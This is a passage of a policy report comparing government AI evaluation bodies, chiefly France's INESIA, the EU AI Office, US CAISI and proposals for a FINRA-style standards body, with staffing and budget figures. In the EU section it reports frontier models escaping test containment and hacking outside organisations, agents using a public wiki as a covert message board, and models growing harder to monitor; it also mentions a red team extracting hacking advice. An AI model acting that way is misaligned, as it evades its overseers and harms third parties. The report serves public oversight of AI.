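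The claim about duplication has better support. ANSSI, Inria and PEReN produced one cyber report when each might have written its own, and ANSSI, which defends French networks, helped run the tests. In Britain, two organisations had to cooperate to achieve the same result. A separate French institute would also have competed with Inria and ANSSI for a small number of specialists.

But a network prevents duplication only among its members. CNIL and the defence ministry's AI agency remain outside INESIA, and a new authority called Ariane now shapes how French public bodies use AI, according to Telecompaper's *French govt establishes new authority for AI and digital systems*. The French Court of Auditors, Cour des comptes (2025), found that the governance of AI policy as a whole remained complex, despite some successful coordination. It also found that most of the schemes in the national AI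 strategy had started slowly, and that only 35 per cent of the funds had been used by the end of June 2025. These findings concern much more than safety, but INESIA works within the same system.

The objection that no single body is responsible for the mandate is stronger in India than in France. The SGDSN has a direct interest in knowing whether a model can attack French infrastructure, and it controls ANSSI, which can test for this. If Inria and LNE lost interest, ANSSI could continue the cyber tests. India's hub has no testers of its own, so a danger that no researcher proposes to study may go unstudied.

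Both countries could fix this while keeping their networks. France could appoint one head for INESIA and give that person a few permanent evaluators at the SGDSN and the authority to sign access agreements for all four members. India would need a larger change because it would first have to fund a team to test frontier models, and its entire current safety budget would barely pay for a small one.

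## European Union: model evaluation inside the regulator

The European Union's AI Office tests models to enforce the EU AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and model access from companies with models on the European market, and the European Commission can fine those that refuse. By contrast, developers can legally turn down the French and British institutes. By early December the office had sent many formal questions, but the Commission had not announced any fines.

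### A part of the Commission

The AI Office is part of the Commission, the EU's executive, and is not a separate legal entity. It sits in the department for digital policy, DG CONNECT, under Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. It started in mid-2024 with €46.5 million from existing budgets. CFG pointed out that the Commission had designed the office around the AI Act and added the duties of a safety institute later, when governments announced an international network of such institutes.

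The European Commission divides the office into six units. The AI safety unit deals with the most capable models, and the regulation and compliance unit checks whether companies follow the act. The other four work on research, innovation and uses of AI in areas such as health, so the office promotes AI as well as regulating it.

The act calls a model "general-purpose" if it can do many different tasks and other products can build on it. Companies that provide such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the South Korean threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*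 (2026) lists chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among these dangers.

National authorities supervise most other AI systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, gave the AI Office sole responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). The office therefore supervises ChatGPT as well as the OpenAI models behind it, while a national authority normally supervises a bank's chatbot that runs on the same models.

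### From a question to a fine

Four articles of the act contain the office's main powers, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out:

1. **Request information (Article 91).** The office can demand a model's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance.
2. **Evaluate the model (Article 92).** If the documents leave doubts, or the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can demand access and test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
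3. **Demand measures (Article 93).** The Commission can tell a company to meet its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
4. **Fine the company (Article 101).** The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €30 billion could pay up to €900 million.

The Commission doesn't have to go through all four steps. It can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer, or for refusing access to a model, even if nobody has found anything wrong with the model. Before it orders a measure, it normally holds a "structured dialogue" with the company, which can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding.

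The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but all four powers did not apply until 2 August 2026, so for a year the Commission could do little if a company ignored its duties. The Omnibus left the start date for these powers unchanged. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) explains that the Omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

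### The first four months

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies received requests, mostly about safety and copyright (The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026)). According to Cornelißen, the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the office. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, found them less simple than their title, "Simple request for information" (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). He had found the office's supervision "very cooperative" before the requests.

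OpenAI and Anthropic were already in contact with the office because of two incidents they had disclosed in July. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Both companies volunteered documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reported from Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

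The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The act also requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported an incident in which its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission would not say when the report arrived. That month its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

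*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or January. The Commission answered that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The companies have a serious legal defence, because the act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could still treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment, but some lawyers doubt the law goes that far. The answer matters beyond these two cases, because if the exemption covers everything a company does with a model before putting it on the market, the office has its weakest rights at the stage when testers most want access.

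There is no public sign yet that the office has used its power to evaluate a model. Another EU body, the cybersecurity agency ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos before the Commission could compel any company to provide access.

### Staff, contracts and outside evaluators

In May 2025 the office had 100 staff and planned to have 140 full-time posts by the end of the year. In June 2026 Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández (2026), *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A month later an official told Soares (2026) that the office had 145 staff, with 38 in the safety unit and 34 in the compliance unit (*Brussels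 Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Stan (2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). These small differences probably come from staff joining and leaving between counts.

About a quarter of the office therefore works on AI safety. The group SaferAI thinks such a small staff should focus on the few companies that build the most capable models. The Commission has asked for 38 more people to enforce the act, but hiring them depends on the EU's 2027 budget.

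In the summer it advertised about 40 posts for contract agents, including technology specialists, lawyers and operations staff, with a deadline of 8 September, according to Forkast (2026). Contract agents are temporary employees on a lower pay scale than permanent EU officials. The Commission can recruit them faster than officials but can normally keep them for no more than six years. Basic pay for graduates starts at a little over €4,000 a month, before allowances and free of national income tax. A young engineer may find this attractive, but a senior researcher at an AI company would take a very large pay cut.

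The office can also have independent experts carry out evaluations on its behalf, according to the act's preamble (SpringLex, 2024). In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including separate contracts for weapons-related risks, cyber attacks and loss of control. Contractors make sense for a subject such as virology, because the office may need expertise in it only a few times a year.

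Many good evaluators also work for developers, checking their models. The office is therefore developing a way to score evaluators on skill and independence. In July 2026, it discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations (the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*).

A workshop in January 2027 will cover "embedded evaluations", in which outsiders work inside a company for a long period with nearly the same access as its employees. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks how long these evaluators should stay, what they may publish and whether they should wait before taking another job in the field. They could see unreleased models and internal records that the office's staff may have no clear right to inspect.

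### The long search for scientific leadership

The office was slow to fill its two main scientific posts. The safety unit had no head until December 2025, a year and a half after the office was set up. The Commission then chose Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*).

The search for a lead scientific adviser took even longer. The Commission first looked among its own staff, as MLex reported in *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel objected in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that an internal official was unlikely to have the right credentials, and that a weak appointment would make it harder to recruit other scientists.

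The Commission advertised for a lead scientific adviser on AI in November and December 2024. *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the Commission received dozens of applications but still had no adviser in May 2025. It preferred a European candidate, which ruled out or discouraged many people with experience at the leading American companies. The Commission had reason to be careful, because in 2023 it had chosen an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, and she withdrew after protests from politicians including President Macron of France.

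The Commission announced Alessandro Abate as Lead Scientific Advisor when enforcement began in August 2026, about 20 months after the post was advertised. Abate is an Italian professor at Oxford who works on verification, the use of mathematics to check that a system stays within set limits. He studies systems that behave partly at random, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. His work is close to the problem of controlling AI agents, but testing language models for dangerous abilities takes a different skill.

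By then the office could also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, appointed in June 2026 for two years. Most are academics, but the panel also includes Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave, who lead organisations that test frontier models. The panel can alert the office to a systemic risk, which gives the office grounds to evaluate a model. It also contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel supplies some of the expertise the office lacks, but its members have other jobs and cannot run the office's tests day to day.

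### Should the tester also enforce the law?

CFG, which had raised the problem of trust, suggested in 2024 that the office concentrate on enforcement and leave risk assessment to a new scientific body. An engineer who notices something odd in an unreleased model might message a tester at the British institute the same day, but a lawyer would probably want to review the message first if the tester's colleagues could start proceedings against the company.

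Test results can also become legal evidence. The company may challenge every detail, so the testers have to document their work to a standard that would satisfy a court. A rough early result could be a useful warning, but a regulator may hesitate to share it before confirming it.

Supporters of the combined role reply that a company can withdraw voluntary access at any time, as Britain found in autumn 2026. They add that a regulator without testers would have to rely on what companies tell it. In an open letter described by Uuk, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned that the strictest duties in the act rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself.

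The office's record before August 2026 supports both sides. In March an official complained that larger companies were hesitant to share information, even a summary of training data that the act already required (Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The companies may have feared that the office would later use the information against them, or they may have ignored a duty that nobody could yet enforce. In May, however, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new GPT-5.5-Cyber despite the coming fines, while talks with Anthropic about Mythos were at an earlier stage (Sharecast News (2026)).

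The events since August are better evidence that legal powers are useful. OpenAI and Anthropic had sent the office documents that it found inadequate, and both replied once it made formal requests. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the new answers are complete, but an incomplete answer can now lead to a fine.

ENISA's tests give the critics some support, because the companies let an agency that cannot fine them test some of their most capable models. But ENISA also assists DG CONNECT, so the companies had little reason to assume that its findings would stay within ENISA.

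The argument over the research exemption is a clearer example of the drawbacks of combining evaluation and regulation. The British institute can ask a company what went wrong without first establishing that a law covers the incident. The AI Office can ask too, but it may have to defend any further action in court. American pressure makes acting harder still. In the summer President Trump threatened the EU over a fine of €890 million on Google under a different law, and action against OpenAI based on a test result could easily become part of the same dispute.

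A separate institute would take years to build and would compete with the office for the same few experts. The Commission could instead adapt its approach to cartel cases, where it reduces or cancels fines for companies that come forward early. Promising similar leniency to developers that promptly report dangerous test results would give them a reason to talk to the safety unit, and the office could still demand access from those that do not report.

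## What placement changes: access, secrecy, publication and independence

Of the ten bodies described so far, only the AI Office can force a developer to let it test a model. The other nine need the developer's consent, and they differ mainly in who hires their leaders and who can withhold a report. Few governments have published rules on either point, so "probably" in the table marks an inference from who employs the staff and who pays for the work.

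| Case | Host body | Legal basis | Power to compel | Who appoints the head | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Cabinet Office | Ministers' decision | No | Cabinet Office, probably | Ministers |
| United States | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Commerce secretary's decision | No | Commerce Department, but the White House has overruled it | White House and Commerce officials |
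| South Korea | ETRI, a state laboratory | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | No | ETRI and the science ministry | ETRI or the ministry, probably |
| Japan | IPA, a promotion agency | Government decision | No | The government and the IPA, probably | The government or the IPA, probably |
| Australia | Industry department | Government decision | No | The department | The department or its minister |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Designation by the IMDA | No | The university, probably | The IMDA for its own reports, but not easily for academic papers |
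| Canada | Industry ministry, with CIFAR and the National Research Council | Government decision | No | The ministry for its office, CIFAR for its research programme | The ministry for its own reports, but not easily for grant holders' papers |
| France | None; the SGDSN and the DGE steer four members | Government decision | No | No single head | The SGDSN and the DGE, probably |
| India | IndiaAI Mission | Cabinet programme and minister's announcement | No | No separate head | The ministry for the hub's reports, probably |
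| European Union | European Commission | EU AI Act | Yes | The Commission | The Commission |

Governments rarely announce that they have stopped a report. The public learned of the pause at CAISI from the press, so other governments may have stopped reports without the public finding out.

### Four kinds of independence

A politician who calls for an "independent" institute may mean independence from the companies whose models it tests, from ministers, from its host body's other priorities, or in what its scientists publish. Most of the ten bodies have only one or two of these four kinds of independence.

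An institute is independent of companies if they cannot influence its findings by withdrawing access, money or the prospect of a job. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) notes that most institutes need companies' goodwill to get access to their models. The AI Office does not, because the Commission can fine a company that refuses access. But the Commission's political leaders decide on fines, so the office, though fairly independent of companies, is not at all independent of politicians.

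Canada's grant holders have the opposite mix. Ministers cannot dictate their conclusions, but developers can refuse them access to unreleased models. CAISI's independence from developers varies by model. It does not need DeepSeek's cooperation, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, but it relies on American developers for access to their unreleased models.

The host body's own priorities are easier to overlook. The IMDA in Singapore and the DGE in France both promote industry, and ETRI's president oversees many other departments. Testing can lose funding when money is short, even if the host isn't hostile to safety. CAISI is better placed because its host, NIST, specialises in measurement, but White House officials still paused CAISI's reports.

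Freedom to publish often depends on custom. UK AISI is part of the government but published its study of AI persuasion in *Science*, so its scientists evidently had permission. A later minister could refuse it. University researchers in Singapore are in a stronger position, though they depend on the IMDA for part of their grant.

### Four claims about placement

Placement in a research laboratory or a standards agency has not always kept politics away from the testers, though many people expect it to. In South Korea, Kim Myung-joo has kept his post at ETRI through a change of government. But in the United States, the White House forced out CAISI's director after four days in April 2026.

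The difference may depend more on the political stakes of the testing than on which organization hosts each institute. CAISI tests models from companies that matter a great deal to the White House, whereas the Korean institute seldom gets access to such models before release. Nobody knows how well ETRI, which hosts the Korean institute, would protect its testers if their results embarrassed the government.

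A second claim is that placing an institute in a ministry gives it influence. The best evidence is Jade Leung's double role at the British institute and in Downing Street. As an adviser she reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to Data Centre Review's *Former OpenAI executive Jade Leung named as Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. Australia's institute is also in a ministry, but its head is several levels below the minister. The Australian government changed its mind about regulation because of the Medicare breach, which the institute had not known about. Leung's influence thus seems to have come from her post as adviser, which a government could also give to the head of an institute in a laboratory.

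Closeness to security agencies is supposed to improve access to models, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, before the Commission could compel any developer to give access. UK AISI also has close security ties. It designs tests with the National Cyber Security Centre, and an earlier interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). It still lost early access in autumn 2026, when the US government asked companies to wait. A developer may trust a security agency with its model, but it also has to consider what its own government wants.

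Such closeness also brings secrecy. The American cyber tests are classified, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised its framework for testing frontier models in August without publishing it. Outside scientists therefore cannot check whether the tests are any good. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggest deciding how to handle secrecy before the first secret finding. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. Under their proposal, a small group with security clearances would use intelligence to improve the tests, but the government would not write them. The testers would then publish a general rating, give the developer confidential findings and classify only the details of a dangerous ability. This seems workable, though officials would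 still be tempted to classify embarrassing results.

A legal basis can protect an institute. In the EU, no commissioner can take away the AI Office's power to demand access, because only the EU's legislators can change the AI Act. Statutory protection has proved weaker in the United States. For decades, federal law allowed a president to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, only for serious failings. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional, overruling a 1935 precedent. Presidents can now remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The Federal Reserve has kept its independence for now. On the same day, the court voted 5 to 4 to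 let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in her job while her case continues (Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026)).

A statute could therefore keep CAISI in existence, but it probably could not stop a president from removing its director. A law also does not guarantee money. South Korea's institute has had a legal basis since January 2026 and still has only six evaluators.

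### An independent body

Parliament could also create a body outside every ministry, with its own budget, a board that ministers cannot dismiss at will and the right to publish without permission. None of the ten bodies is set up this way, and no country appears to have such a body for testing frontier models. Some regulators in other fields come close, such as CNIL, France's independent data protection authority.

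*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), one of several proposals for the United States, calls for a body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the developers or by evaluators they choose. That is an overstatement, since UK AISI tests some of the most capable models itself, though only when a developer agrees. Unless the law also gave the new body access to models, it too would depend on the companies, even though it would be independent of ministers.

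Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe AI models. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would instead give much of the work to a private organisation under government supervision.

### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed on 14 July 2026 that the United States set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that brokerage firms pay for. It writes rules for them, inspects them and punishes those that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA.

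The new body would choose a set of benchmarks and keep them up to date. A model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class", wherever it was made and whether or not anyone could download it. Its developer would share it with the body up to 30 days before release. Testers would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyber attacks and biology. They would also check whether an AI agent tries to deceive people or get round its safeguards.

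At first, developers would take part voluntarily. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. Smaller models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. The body would consult the developers about its tests at first, then write the tests itself and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. If the danger grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

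The U.S.-led global AI watchdog that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for would get most of its money from the industry, because it would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power. Hassabis wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board and hoped the watchdog could start work before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

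In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), Thomas, who had proposed a similar body in April, gives a good reason for making it private. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can dismiss the head of almost any agency that might supervise the testers, but not the board members of a private non-profit. Thomas would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, as the core of the supervising agency. NIST would keep the work on standards and on rival countries' models.

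### The objections

Critics object first to the companies paying for their own tests. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold risky investments paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry, but a public majority may not be enough to keep it independent, because public members can acquire new interests over time and the board's priorities may change as a result.

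FINRA's record gives some grounds for concern. It gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but applied the label to none in the first year (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*), although a consulting firm, SLCG, found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. An AI body might find it even harder to be strict, because it might begin with only a handful of firms, while FINRA oversees more than 3,200 (Washington Examiner, *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd*). If one of five companies paid a fifth of the budget, the testers would hesitate to fail its most important model.

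Nguyen and colleagues would let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not for deciding what counts as safe. Public-interest organisations would do the evaluations. Any agreement would tie a company's funding to access, including access to models it uses only internally, so that the company could not quietly withdraw either. This would remove much of the conflict of interest, but someone else would have to pay for the standards.

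There is also a constitutional objection, because American courts do not let Congress give a private organisation the power to punish people unless the government supervises it. In November 2024 an appeals court found by two votes to one that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision (Bloomberg Law, *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues*, 2025). A decision to keep an AI model off the American market could cost its developer billions of dollars and would surely end up in court too.

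The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that more supervision of a private body would satisfy the courts but bring back the delays the body was meant to avoid. Something similar happened in finance, where Congress gave the stock exchanges wide freedom to govern themselves in 1934 and then greatly expanded the SEC's control in 1975. Cato would prefer several smaller bodies, each under an agency that knows its subject, such as CISA for cyber attacks. CAISI would set common minimum standards, and only the government could block a model. One drawback is that a model can be dangerous in several fields, so its developer might face several tests under different rules.

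*Governing AI Without Agencies* treats antitrust law as the main legal limit on self-regulation by AI companies. Competitors that agree to slow down could look like a cartel, even if they do so for safety. Thomas wants Congress to write an exception.

Yoshua Bengio said he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but he wanted a precise plan for making them mandatory. Later events suggest his concern was justified.

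### From a supervised body to a voluntary one

In July the Trump administration was considering a regulator of this kind, with input from the industry (Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which the SEC would have supervised the new body. An executive order was being drafted but stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays a report by The Information.

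OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). It would set rules for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not decided whether it would also test models itself or how it would divide testing with CAISI.

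On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary accord. "They're going to be policing each other," Trump told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a plan based on independent audits and strong internal controls.

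The companies' plan keeps the industry funding in Hassabis's design but drops the federal supervisor. In finance, the SEC can change FINRA's rules and overturn its decisions. Nobody would have that power over the new authority, so a lot would depend on whom it chose as board members and auditors. It could still do useful work on common methods and incident reports, but the public would have little reason to trust it when a test result could harm one of its founders.

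### The transport safety board

The United States has separated an investigator from a powerful department before. Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends ways to prevent them, as an independent agency inside the new Department of Transportation, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. It began work in April 1967 with 185 people from an older aviation agency.

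The board was independent mostly in name. Lush and Hinton explain in *National Transportation Safety Board* that its money and administrative support came through the department. The department also contained the FAA, which writes aircraft safety rules and runs air traffic control. After a crash, the board often had to ask whether the FAA had made a mistake. *National Transportation Safety Board*, a reference article, says Congress separated the board from the department to avoid such conflicts. EBSCO's *National Transportation Safety Board and Forensics* adds that the early board was open to political manipulation.

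Congress passed the Independent Safety Board Act in 1974, and the National Transportation Safety Board left the Department of Transportation on 1 April 1975 (FleetOwner's *NTSB celebrates 50 years of saving lives*). It could now criticise the FAA without depending on the FAA's parent department for its budget. The president nominates its five members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. The law requires the board to investigate every US civil aviation accident, so neither an airline nor a minister can exempt a crash because it is embarrassing.

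The board cannot order anyone to follow its advice, but NTSB's *We Are All Safer* (2005) credits the board's investigations and recommendations with thousands of safety improvements in the thirty years after it left the department. This is the board's own account, and some of the improvements would probably have come anyway. Still, it suggests that an investigator without enforcement powers can achieve a good deal if it can get the evidence and publish its findings.

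The comparison works best where the same office or department both tests and regulates AI. In the EU, the AI Office would have to investigate its own work if a model it had evaluated caused a disaster. In the United States, CAISI belongs to the same department as the bureau that used export controls against Anthropic. Most other institutes do not share a ministry with an AI regulator, so leaving their ministry would not solve the problem Congress faced in 1974.

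A plane crash is also hard to hide, and the law gives investigators access to the wreckage, the flight recorders and other evidence. An AI agent may break into a computer system without anyone outside the company noticing, as happened in Australia. The evidence is then in the developer's records. A board for AI incidents would need a law that requires companies to report them and hand over those records.

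AI safety institutes try to find dangers before a model's release, whereas the NTSB mostly works after an accident. The institutes need access to a product that its owner regards as a trade secret, and they have to finish within weeks, while an accident investigation can take a year or more. After the FAA certifies an aircraft, thousands of nearly identical flights follow, and a lesson from one crash applies to all of them, but a frontier model may be out of date before a report on it appears.

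Even the NTSB's independence is less secure than it was in 1975. *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned a regulator, which the NTSB is not, but a president might use the same reasoning to dismiss the board's members.

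## Staff numbers, pay and directors compared

Among the bodies that test AI for governments, only the British institute and the EU's AI Office are known to have more than a hundred staff. The American and South Korean institutes have about thirty people each, and most of the others do not publish staff numbers.

### Headcounts and budgets

The table uses the latest public figures. Budget per head is the annual budget divided by the headcount, in US dollars.

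| Institute | Headcount | Technical staff | Budget | Budget per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About 200 (September 2026) | More than 100 | £66 million a year | About $440,000 |
| United States | 34 (September 2026) | No figure | About $15 million (fiscal 2026) | About $440,000 |
| South Korea | About 30 (January 2026) | 6 evaluators (September 2026) | No separate figure | Unknown |
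| Japan | No figure (July 2026) | No figure | No figure | Unknown |
| Australia | No figure | One of four planned teams | About A$8.8 million a year until mid-2029 | Unknown |
| Singapore | No figure | No figure | S$50 million grant from October 2022, which also pays for other work | Unknown |
| Canada | No figure for the office; more than 55 outside experts | No figure | C$10 million a year, before the increase promised in June 2026 | Unknown |
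| France | No staff of its own | Researchers from four members | No separate figure | Unknown |
| India | No figure | No testers at the hub | About $2.5 million over five years | Unknown |
| EU AI Office | 145 (July 2026) | 38 in the safety unit | €46.5 million to start in 2024; no annual figure | Unknown |

Edaily reported 200 evaluators at the British institute and 34 at the American one, but the British figure probably includes all staff. The British AI Security Institute counts more than 100 technical staff and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute had roughly 100 employees in May. That figure probably covers only technical staff, because the Asia Business Daily had already reported a total of about 130 in November 2024.

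Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that Britain's institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. This fits the figure of 34 staff at CAISI if Transformer also left out the British policy and operations staff.

Figures for the American budget also differ. The Associated Press used the $10 million that Congress provides each year, about an eighth of the British budget. IFP, a Washington think tank, adds half of a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising government technology, for a fiscal 2026 total of about $15 million, or a sixth of the British budget.

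With the loan, the two institutes had about the same funding per employee, so Britain's advantage was mainly its larger staff. But the loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026. With $10 million, CAISI has about $290,000 per employee, while IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads, so the centre may struggle to keep even its present staff. The administration's budget request would raise its funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, according to NIST (2026). The extra $17 million would pay for about 48 more people if none of it were spent on computing.

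Headcounts also omit people who work for an institute but aren't on its staff. Scale's engineers built the DualChem benchmark that FedScoop described, but no count of CAISI's staff includes them. The British institute funds outside researchers with more than £15 million in grants. It also has priority access to public supercomputers worth over £1.5 billion, which its annual budget presumably doesn't include.

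The British testers, who have the larger staff, seem to find more weaknesses in models than CAISI does. Transformer noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British testers found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported findings privately, so this is only weak evidence about the quality of its work.

### What thirty people can cover

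The calculation below is an illustration. It describes no particular institute, and most of its assumptions are guesses.

1. **Management and support.** Of 30 people, four manage the institute and keep it running. IFP assumes six to ten technical employees for each support employee, which would mean three or four here.
2. **Policy and international work.** Five people advise ministers and three deal with other countries, which leaves 18 testers.
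3. **Working time.** Employees of the British institute get at least 41 days a year for leave, public holidays, volunteering and training, according to the AI Security Institute. On the same terms, each tester works about 44 weeks, and the 18 together have 792 person-weeks.
4. **New tests.** The testers spend half of this time building new tests and repairing old ones. The other 396 person-weeks are for testing models, with 99 each for cyber attacks, biology, loss of control and safeguards.

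None of the institutes appears to publish how many person-weeks a test takes. The closest figure is from The New York Times, which reported that the British institute released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. This is elapsed time, and the testers may have had the model for longer. If five people spent two weeks on the cyber tests, those tests would take ten person-weeks, and covering four subjects at that rate would take 40 person-weeks per model.

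Anthropic, OpenAI and three Chinese developers alone released at least a dozen important models in 2026. With other developers included, 20 models a year is a reasonable estimate. Testing all of them would take 800 person-weeks, about twice what the institute has.

| Changed assumption | Person-weeks available | Person-weeks per model | Models fully tested, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 396 | 40 | About 10 |
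| Each test takes half as long | 396 | 20 | About 20 |
| Each test takes twice as long | 396 | 80 | About 5 |
| Nobody builds new tests | 792 | 40 | About 20 |
| 6 testers instead of 18, as in South Korea | 132 | 40 | About 3 |

The institute would probably stop building new tests first, because they have no deadline, while developers waiting to release a model want results now. It could then test nearly every model for a year, but its old tests would soon be too easy. Experts needed five months to build the Zero Energy range, and the newest models beat it at once. If four people had worked on the range full-time, they would have used about 87 of the 99 person-weeks that a cyber team in this example has for new tests in a year. IFP assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major changes, which now looks far too optimistic for cyber attacks.

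Next, the institute would probably skip minor versions of models it had already tested. After that it would cut long experiments, especially on loss of control, where results seldom require action within the week. In biology, it would use a set of questions instead of uplift studies with laboratory volunteers, which can take months. It would keep quick checks of safeguards longer, since in the spring the British red team needed only about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

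IFP's cheaper plan for CAISI, at $26 million a year, makes similar cuts. The centre would keep its core tests for weapons, cyber attacks, propaganda and backdoors. It would drop joint research with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and have little time to work with companies or to tell intelligence agencies what to look for. The full plan costs $84 million, including $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for running tests and following the field. If all $38.3 million of those two sums went to staff at $350,000 each, it would cover about 110 people, about six times the 18 testers in the example.

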